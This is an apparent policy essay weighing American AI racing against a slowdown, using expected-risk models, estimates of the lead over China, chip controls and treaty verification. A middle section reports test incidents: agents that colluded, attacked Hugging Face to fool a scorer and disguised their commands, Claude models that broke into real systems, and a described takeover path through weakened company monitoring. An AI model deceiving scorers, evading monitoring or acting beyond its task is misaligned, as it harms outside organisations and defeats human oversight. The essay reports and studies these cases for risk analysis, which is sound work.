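A misaligned superintelligence would harm both countries, whoever built it, so *m* has to include disasters caused by Chinese AI as well as American AI. This can strengthen the case for racing. Suppose the United States has a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence first if it slows down and an 80% chance if it races, and that China gets there first otherwise. Suppose also that, without time pressure, American developers would lose control of their system 10% of the time and Chinese developers 25% of the time.

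| | US slows down | US races, no less carefully | US races, and haste adds 11 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 19% | 13% | 24% |

If racing made nobody less careful, it would reduce both dangers, and there would be no trade-off between them. In this example, the break-even point is six points of added risk that each side loses control. If haste adds 11 points, *m* is 5.

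Dominance requires China to win and also keep control of what it has built. In the example, the chance of both is 45% if the United States slows down and about 13% if it races in haste. If superintelligence had a one in three chance of giving its owner lasting supremacy over nuclear-armed rivals, racing would cut the risk of dominance from 15% to about 4%. That makes *a* about 11, and racing is better if dominance is at least roughly half as bad as catastrophe.

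The result depends heavily on the assumption that American developers are safer. If they lost control as often as Chinese developers, *m* would rise to 11, and dominance would have to be slightly worse than catastrophe to justify the race.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

The most detailed public evidence on misalignment comes from American models. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

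The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents disguised some of their commands, though only in small tests. The reasoning the investigators saw about disguising commands always concerned the scorer, never the people who might read the transcripts.

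Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the Hugging Face attack far more alarming than earlier cases of AI cheating. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) places it more than half of the way from those cases to a full AI takeover. She fears that agents will next establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of how it develops AI, and by then governments and armed forces might depend on its systems. In late August she thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months.

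One of her readers suspected that the agents were just trying hard to complete their task, and that deception had become useful for doing so. That is probably a better description of their motives, but it offers limited comfort, because a system that lies and steals to finish a task can do great damage without wanting power. The explanation matters more for the choice of strategy. Companies could fix much of the behaviour without slowing down for long if impossible exercises and leaky test environments caused it, but they may need much more time if ordinary training rewards it. The team could not determine which explanation is right, because it had only six days at OpenAI and did not examine earlier incidents in training.

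Other companies' models have misbehaved too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to break into a system when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts presumably offered none.

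A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation explains less of what happened in Britain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, later replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

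### What outsiders can confirm

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe unnoticed misalignment. It acknowledges as limitations that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

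METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards and alignment training reassured them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal version of the report.

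Safety that comes from a model's weakness disappears as the model improves, so it provides little evidence about *m*, which concerns the more powerful systems that a race would produce. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

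The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help competitors. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a more powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Even a government with full access would have to estimate *m* largely by judgement.

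### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the danger range from negligible to almost certain. The figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom from AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (10–25% in other statements) | Things going "really, really badly" |
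| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | Doom from AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | Doom from AI |

The concern extends beyond a few famous people. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading machine-learning conferences, in which 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But Hinton himself says such numbers are wild guesses. Some of the figures also include people's misuse of AI, which is a different danger from misalignment.

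These experts worry mostly about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

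The quantity *m* is the difference between the risk with a race and the risk without one, so none of these figures is *m*. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could disagree about racing if one thought slowing down would cut the risk to 5% and the other thought only to 19%. Someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy may see little value in a short delay but enormous value in never building superintelligence.

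The AI Futures Project puts the danger at 75% at full speed and about 40% if America slows down as much as its lead allows. Refusing to slow down at all therefore has an *m* of 35 points and gains little against dominance. Even someone who thinks the project has exaggerated the danger tenfold would get an *m* of 3.5 points, so slowing down within the lead looks attractive under a wide range of views. The choice is much harder once a slowdown would let China catch up.

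### Could AI disarm a rival?

Amodei argues that even if Chinese developers kept their AI under control, a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A country with a large enough advantage might use AI to break into a rival's command systems, design better weapons and coordinate more of them than human officers could follow. If AI could also defeat nuclear deterrence, that country might get its way through threats alone.

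Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks this argument skips too many steps. The country with the best model may not make the most use of AI, as in Anthropic's second scenario for 2028. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that can get them to the battlefield. For Bauschard, the important questions are whether one side gains a specific ability that the other cannot counter, and whether that gap lasts beyond the next model release.

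The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 supports his scepticism. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first and were unwilling to start another war to preserve their lead. A monopoly on superintelligence might be easier to use, since disabling a rival's weapons would not require killing millions of people. But its owner would still need to be confident that the attack would work completely the first time.

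Bauschard's point about factories also favors China, the world's largest manufacturer, which could turn a lead in models into drones and robots faster than the United States could. On balance, the evidence that better AI would give a country a serious military advantage is stronger than the evidence that it would let that country disarm a nuclear state. In the worked example, lowering the chance of lasting supremacy from one in three to one in six would cut *a* to about 5, and racing would then make sense only if dominance were almost as bad as catastrophe.

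Bauschard also raises Katzke and Futerman's objection that AI powerful enough to overwhelm a rival might escape its own government's control. Amodei partly avoids this objection by saying that Chinese projects would first have to survive the risk of misalignment. But the objection rules out counting the same Chinese victory as both a misalignment catastrophe and a dictatorship.

Racing might also start a war, a risk the rule leaves out. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. If that risk is substantial, it counts against racing even when both *m* and *a* are estimated correctly.

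### Would dominance last?

Dictatorships have usually depended on large numbers of people, who can change sides. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informers, yet when some 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces did not open fire. The regime fell within months. AI could do the informers' work, and armed robots could replace security forces who might refuse to shoot.

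AI could also weaken the check that death places on dictators. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners, and Mao's successors abandoned much of his economic policy. A ruler might instead leave behind AI that kept enforcing his orders. But such a regime would depend on AI remaining obedient for generations while the world changed, and rivals at home might fight over who gave it instructions. A foreign power that still had nuclear weapons or could build comparable AI might also put pressure on the regime.

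Whether authoritarian dominance would be permanent matters because a dictatorship that lasts 30 years is far less bad than one that lasts forever. Suppose the harm from an AI catastrophe is 100, from permanent dominance 80 and from temporary dominance 20. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of dominance by 10, it is better only if dominance has a more than 50% chance of being permanent. If racing instead raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 points and lowers the chance of dominance by 5, it is worse even if dominance is certain to be permanent. Extinction is always permanent, though people might recover from a lesser loss of control.

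### Power in the country that wins

The rule also leaves out the danger of human tyranny after an American victory. The AI that could keep the Communist Party in power could do the same for an American president, a group of generals or the head of a company. Democracies rely on officials who refuse illegal orders and workers who can strike or report wrongdoing. If AI replaces these people, whoever controls it needs less cooperation from others. Courts and elections would make a takeover harder, but a leader with overwhelming AI might be able to ignore them.

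Companies pose a version of this problem even before anyone wins, because they influence the rules meant to restrain them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The campaigner Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's AI. Amodei replied that strong resistance to corporate power is healthy in a free society, and accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. His November principles would let the government block dangerous models, which would check companies but also give more power to whoever runs the government.

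To include this danger, let *b* be the number of points by which racing raises the chance that someone in the winning democracy seizes lasting power. If that would be as bad as foreign dominance, the benefit of racing falls from *a* to *a* − *b*. With *m* at 5, *a* at 10 and *b* at 3, racing is worthwhile only if dominance is more than 71% as bad as catastrophe, instead of 50%. If *b* is 5, dominance has to be worse than catastrophe, and if *b* is 10, racing doesn't reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

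Americans who want to race therefore have a reason to support strong limits on how their own government and companies may use AI. They would need to put those limits in place before the race ends, because a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to accept them.

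## How large the American lead is and what safety it can buy

The United States can slow down on its own only while it stays ahead of China. The second crux therefore depends on how many months separate the best American and Chinese models, how quickly China would close that gap if American companies slowed down, and whether the extra months would make AI any safer.

### The gap in models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a lag of about eight months when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's figures show the gap widening. The Decoder notes that the centre probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a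 roughly constant gap.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, seemed for a few days to have erased the American lead, but British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best public American models at building the visible parts of websites. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on Artificial Analysis's index. In the government tests, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It also failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 harder exercises, which the best models managed about 20 times.

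Some analysts report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. The Next Web (2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7%, although private investment in American AI was 23 times as large as in Chinese AI. These percentages are hard to convert into time. If the best model answers 95% of a test's questions and its rival answers 92%, the two look nearly equal, but the rival may need a year to gain the last three points.

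By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they could end up as much as nine months behind. Eight months is a reasonable working figure for the lead, though it could be wrong by several months in either direction. The figure covers only models that outsiders can test, and American companies hold back some of their strongest, so their real lead may be longer.

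### The gap in compute

America's advantage in compute is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Its central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still fewer than Colossus 2 has today.

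China has enough buildings and electricity but lacks good chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data-centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

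Compute will matter more if AI takes over AI research, because the number of chips will then limit how many AI researchers a country can run. A follower with an identical model and a tenth of the compute could run only a tenth as many copies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore warns that the gap in models could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. An eight-month lead today may grow by the time recursive self-improvement is well under way.

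### Chip controls after the changes of 2026

Washington first loosened the controls. On 15 January, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began judging them case by case. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that American customers had enough supply, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

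The department later took a stricter line. In May, its export-control bureau, BIS, confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. But a Chinese developer could still legally rent somebody else's chips, for example in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials began to map these rentals after the release of Kimi K3.

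The think tank IFP estimated in October that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their compute by renting chips abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips, according to *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* ("46% of China's AI compute depends on Nvidia chips"; 정, 2026). By early November, Chinese companies were hurrying to sign rental contracts because the House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access (*Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, International Business Times, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was already limiting how much its cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

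On 16 November the department announced a rule to close the gap (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*), and it issued the rule three days later. Remote access to powerful chips now counts as an export. A foreign data centre needs a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s’ worth of compute. Existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI’s *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

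The first effects came quickly. 정 reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai was struggling to finish a model due in November. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas compute. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would improve its models less than half as fast as before. But Moonshot has a reason to emphasise the damage, and developers that rent fewer chips abroad will suffer less.

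For China as a whole, the rule seems likely to slow the growth of AI compute but not stop it. Based on trends before the rule, the IFP expected Chinese AI compute to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented abroad. If China lost all the rented compute and replaced none of it, it would have 6 million at the end of 2027, about a third less than on the earlier trend but still 30% more than a year before.

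Smuggled chips would make up part of the remainder. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Recording methods explain much of that gap, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them first. But servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

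The two estimates of smuggling roughly agree. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power just over a million (newer chips would give more compute for the same power). The IFP's 22% also comes to about a million. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress pays for them, 65 a year later. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

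### How much China learns from American models

In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China, and that this corresponded to a lead of one to two years. The observed lag is eight months. The difference gives a very rough idea of how much Chinese developers gain from copying and from using their chips well.

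Developers that are behind can copy published or leaked methods. After OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. But a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copying also helps the leaders, as American companies have adopted methods that DeepSeek published.

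Training on a rival's answers favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has nobody better to copy. Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that Chinese laboratories did this to make up for their shortage of compute. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model this way. Epoch AI estimates that the technique can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The copies tend to be worse than the original in ways that popular tests miss, and small copies lose more ability than large ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. Among the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, one about a twentieth of R1's size scored 62%, and the smallest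 scored 34%.

K3's weakness at hacking fits the theory that it was trained partly on answers from American models. The public versions of those models refuse many requests to attack computer systems, so their answers would contain little about hacking for K3 to learn from. Moonshot may also have cared more about coding than about hacking.

The steady gap since 2023 does not establish that Chinese developers depend on American models. Copying could keep them a fixed distance behind, but so could compute growing at the same rate in both countries, which is how Epoch AI interprets the gap. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers who relied on copying would slow down too, while independent ones would keep going and overtake them.

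*America First* raises the hope that the United States might slow AI progress worldwide by slowing only its own companies, though its author calls this speculation. The essay proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. It also raises the possibility of American companies slowing their public releases more than their internal research. That would protect the lead by giving rivals less to copy, but it would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI inside the companies.

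Theft of a finished model could erase an eight-month lead overnight. A government that plans to use its lead to make time for safety work therefore has to protect its companies' models first.

### Spending the lead

If the United States had an eight-month lead, measured in months of American progress at full speed, and slowed to half speed, China would take 16 months to catch up at full speed. The United States would make eight months of progress in that time, so the slowdown would delay its development by eight months. If chip controls or having nothing to copy held China to three-quarters of full speed, the lead would last 32 months and the delay would be 16 months.

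If the leader is L months ahead and moves at speed u while the rival moves at speed v, the lead lasts L ÷ (v − u) months. The delay is that number of months multiplied by 1 − u.

| American speed | Rival at full speed | Rival at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | Lead lasts 8 months, delay 8 | Lead lasts about 11 months, delay about 11 |
| Half speed | Lead lasts 16 months, delay 8 | Lead lasts 32 months, delay 16 |
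| Two-thirds speed | Lead lasts 24 months, delay 8 | Lead lasts 96 months, delay 32 |

If the rival is moving at full speed, the leader can delay its own development by exactly the length of its lead before the rival catches up, whether it halts or only slows down. If the rival is slower, a gentle slowdown gives the leader more total delay than a halt, because the rival takes longer to close the gap. If the leader slows below the rival's speed, the lead shrinks at a rate set by the difference between their speeds, and if it only slows to the rival's speed, the lead never runs out.

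China's dependence on American models would have a similar effect. If half of China's progress came from copying, and that half slowed along with American progress, China would fall to three-quarters of its speed when the United States fell to half, and the delay would again be 16 months. This estimate probably overstates the benefit, because Chinese developers would have less to copy as they drew closer and would put more effort into their own methods.

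These figures also assume that the United States is willing to let China catch up. If it wanted to keep a three-month lead, it could use only five months, for a delay of five or ten months. If the true lead is four months, the delays are half those in the table. A government would know its lead only roughly, and it might not learn that it had used too much until the rival released something better.

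### A model of why leaders cut corners

A leader may also choose not to use its lead for safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use game theory to model how much safety competing teams choose. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

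A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Winning is worth more than losing if s is greater than Δ ÷ e, and the follower will then undercut the leader. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is one half, the same increase as from doubling the lead.

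Solving the model for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams, no information | Two teams, full information | Five teams, no information | Five teams, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk. Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, take less risk than teams that know everything, because rivals who can see that they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety would win the race. Risk also falls when capability matters more relative to corner-cutting. If capability ranges from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the risk for two fully informed teams with maximum enmity falls from 67% to 23%, because the leader is usually too far ahead for the follower to catch by being reckless.

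The model supports Anthropic's view that a larger lead lets a developer be more careful. It also gives reason to worry about the entente's threats, since a rival that expects to be overthrown has high enmity. But the percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the model's teams choose only once, cannot copy or sabotage one another, and know exactly how dangerous their own AI is. The teams also cannot make agreements. A treaty would require each side to know a good deal about the other, so the result about information does not mean that secrecy is safer in practice.

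### What the extra time is worth

Amodei argues for slowing down now, rather than in 2023, because researchers finally have dangerous models to study, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates. In 2023 nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents cooperate to deceive a scorer, because no model could do it. Researchers can now reproduce such behaviour, change the training and see whether the behaviour stops.

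Lifland and MIRI doubt that a year or two is enough. If researchers still lack the basic idea for controlling superintelligence, several more months of work with weaker models may produce many small fixes without solving the problem.

Researchers disagree about how quickly more work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% with no delay. One researcher thinks each extra year of work would halve it, and another thinks halving it would take ten years.

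| Delay | Risk if it halves every year | Risk if it halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 8 months | 16% | 24% |
| 16 months | 10% | 23% |

The first researcher thinks the United States can use its existing lead to reduce risk substantially without any agreement with China. The second thinks even the longer delay would reduce risk by only about two points, and that only a long international slowdown would help much. Current evidence does not settle which of them is right. Companies have learned to fix many specific faults within months, which supports the first view. But the reviewers who called Anthropic's current risk low attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, which supports the second.

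The timing of the delay also matters. One reason to save the lead for later is that work on more capable models teaches researchers more about the systems they fear, and those models can do more of the research themselves. But if progress suddenly accelerates, a government that waited may have no time to introduce the slowdown. Some work, such as protecting models from theft, is useful at any stage and would help preserve the lead for when it is most valuable.

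### What safety rules cost in speed

Many safety measures use up almost none of the lead. A 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay examined American bills that would require companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. It estimated that the tests might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies thought staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and the essay allowed another 1% for the next round of rules.

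If having ten times the compute puts a company one to two years ahead, a 2% increase in costs sets it back by about three to six days. Even a 10% increase would set it back by only two to four weeks. By the same conversion, selling China enough chips to cut the American compute advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by about 8 to 17 months. Someone who opposes testing rules because of competition with China should therefore oppose large chip sales far more strongly.

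This argument applies to disclosure and testing, which legislators were debating in 2025, but not to pacing, which is meant to slow companies down. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes could delay full automation of AI research by about two months, or roughly a quarter of an eight-month lead. Some safety rules may lengthen the lead. California's law requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models, and precautions that make it harder for an AI to escape also make it harder for a Chinese spy to steal it.

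## Whether a slowdown could be checked

An eight-month lead allows only a short slowdown, and a longer one requires China to slow down too. Asked in an interview whether the United States would pause if AI became intolerably risky, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on (AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). The assurance game requires each country to be confident that the other is holding back, and verification could provide that confidence. Unlike the spying that MAIM relies on, verification needs the consent of the inspected country, which will refuse any check that exposes too many of its secrets.

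### Why inspectors would count chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips have to be manufactured, housed and powered. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think that a treaty's members could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Large data centres are also conspicuous. The biggest contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

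Compute is only a rough measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats checking whether each system is safe as the ideal, but considers the science of AI safety too undeveloped for that and uses training compute instead. Inspectors might prove that a developer stayed under a compute limit without learning whether its model was harmless.

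### What each check can show

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a country has to show that its declared AI work follows the rules and that it is not doing any large-scale work in secret. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table covers the layers that need consent, along with the registers and inspections that would support them.

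| Check | What it can show | Does it exist today? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Only as public estimates | The size and location of a country's AI industry |
| Declared sites | Where the large data centres are | The method does, from nuclear treaties | Little that satellites do not already show |
| Inspections | Whether the chips are there, and whether they are switched off | Yes | The site's layout and equipment |
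| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared work | The meters do, but the analysis needs more research | When a company is doing its largest runs |
| Network taps | What work the chips did | As small pilots | Models and customers' data, unless a sealed system does the analysis |
| Security features inside chips | Which software and model a chip ran | In commercial versions | Little, unless someone breaks the protection |
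| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Nearly ready | Whatever the employee knows, unless the programme limits what to report |

A register would be much more reliable for new chips than for old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies or to Chinese ones, but hundreds of thousands to a few million have no known owner. Public counts are also rough. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), one correction in April removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total.

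Inspectors can count chips and confirm that they are off, but they cannot see what a running chip is computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates inspectors' visits as established but invasive. Video inspections are less mature and intrude mainly during setup. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that visits take a lot of labour and leave chips unchecked between visits.

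Baker and colleagues want several layers because each has different weaknesses. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a given violation, and they worked independently, all six would miss it about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). The three that rely on people would all miss it about 22% of the time. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also coach the people inspectors interview.

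### Proving what a chip did without exposing it

A company will not let a rival's inspectors read its models or its customers' messages. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes how they could check its work anyway:

1. Network taps record the data that passes between the company's chips. The company keeps the recordings.
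2. The inspectors receive only a cryptographic fingerprint of each recording, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the recording.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some recordings at random. The company loads them into a sealed computer system that both sides guard, and the fingerprints reveal any substitution.
4. The sealed system repeats the computation and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, for example that the chips ran a permitted model and did no training.

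Random checks can be sparse and still deter cheating. If one job in every 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 3,000 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. A government that wants to cheat secretly fails if inspectors catch it even once.

The harder problem is telling whether a mismatch comes from cheating or faulty equipment. If faulty equipment spoiled one check in 10,000, a system that made a million checks a day would raise 100 false alarms. A party that cheated could dismiss a real violation as one more fault, or a nervous rival could treat a fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate any other mismatches.

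Features built into chips could make some of this checking simpler. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets a company run agreed code on private data and reveal only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on data they kept secret from one another. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both governments oversee.

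*Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that building stronger protection into the chip itself would take more than two years, so Nvidia could ship such chips in 2028 at the earliest. This is a good reason to prefer devices that engineers can attach to existing hardware, as Cankaya does.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a treaty caps the compute for any training run, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every N months. After t months, developers can reach a capability under the cap that would have required 2^(t/N) times the cap when the treaty began.

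At the rate given earlier, a fall to about a third each year, N is about 7.6 months. That estimate predates the acceleration Amodei described in 2026, so the table also shows a faster rate, along with a slower one.

| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times looser | 64 times | 512 times |
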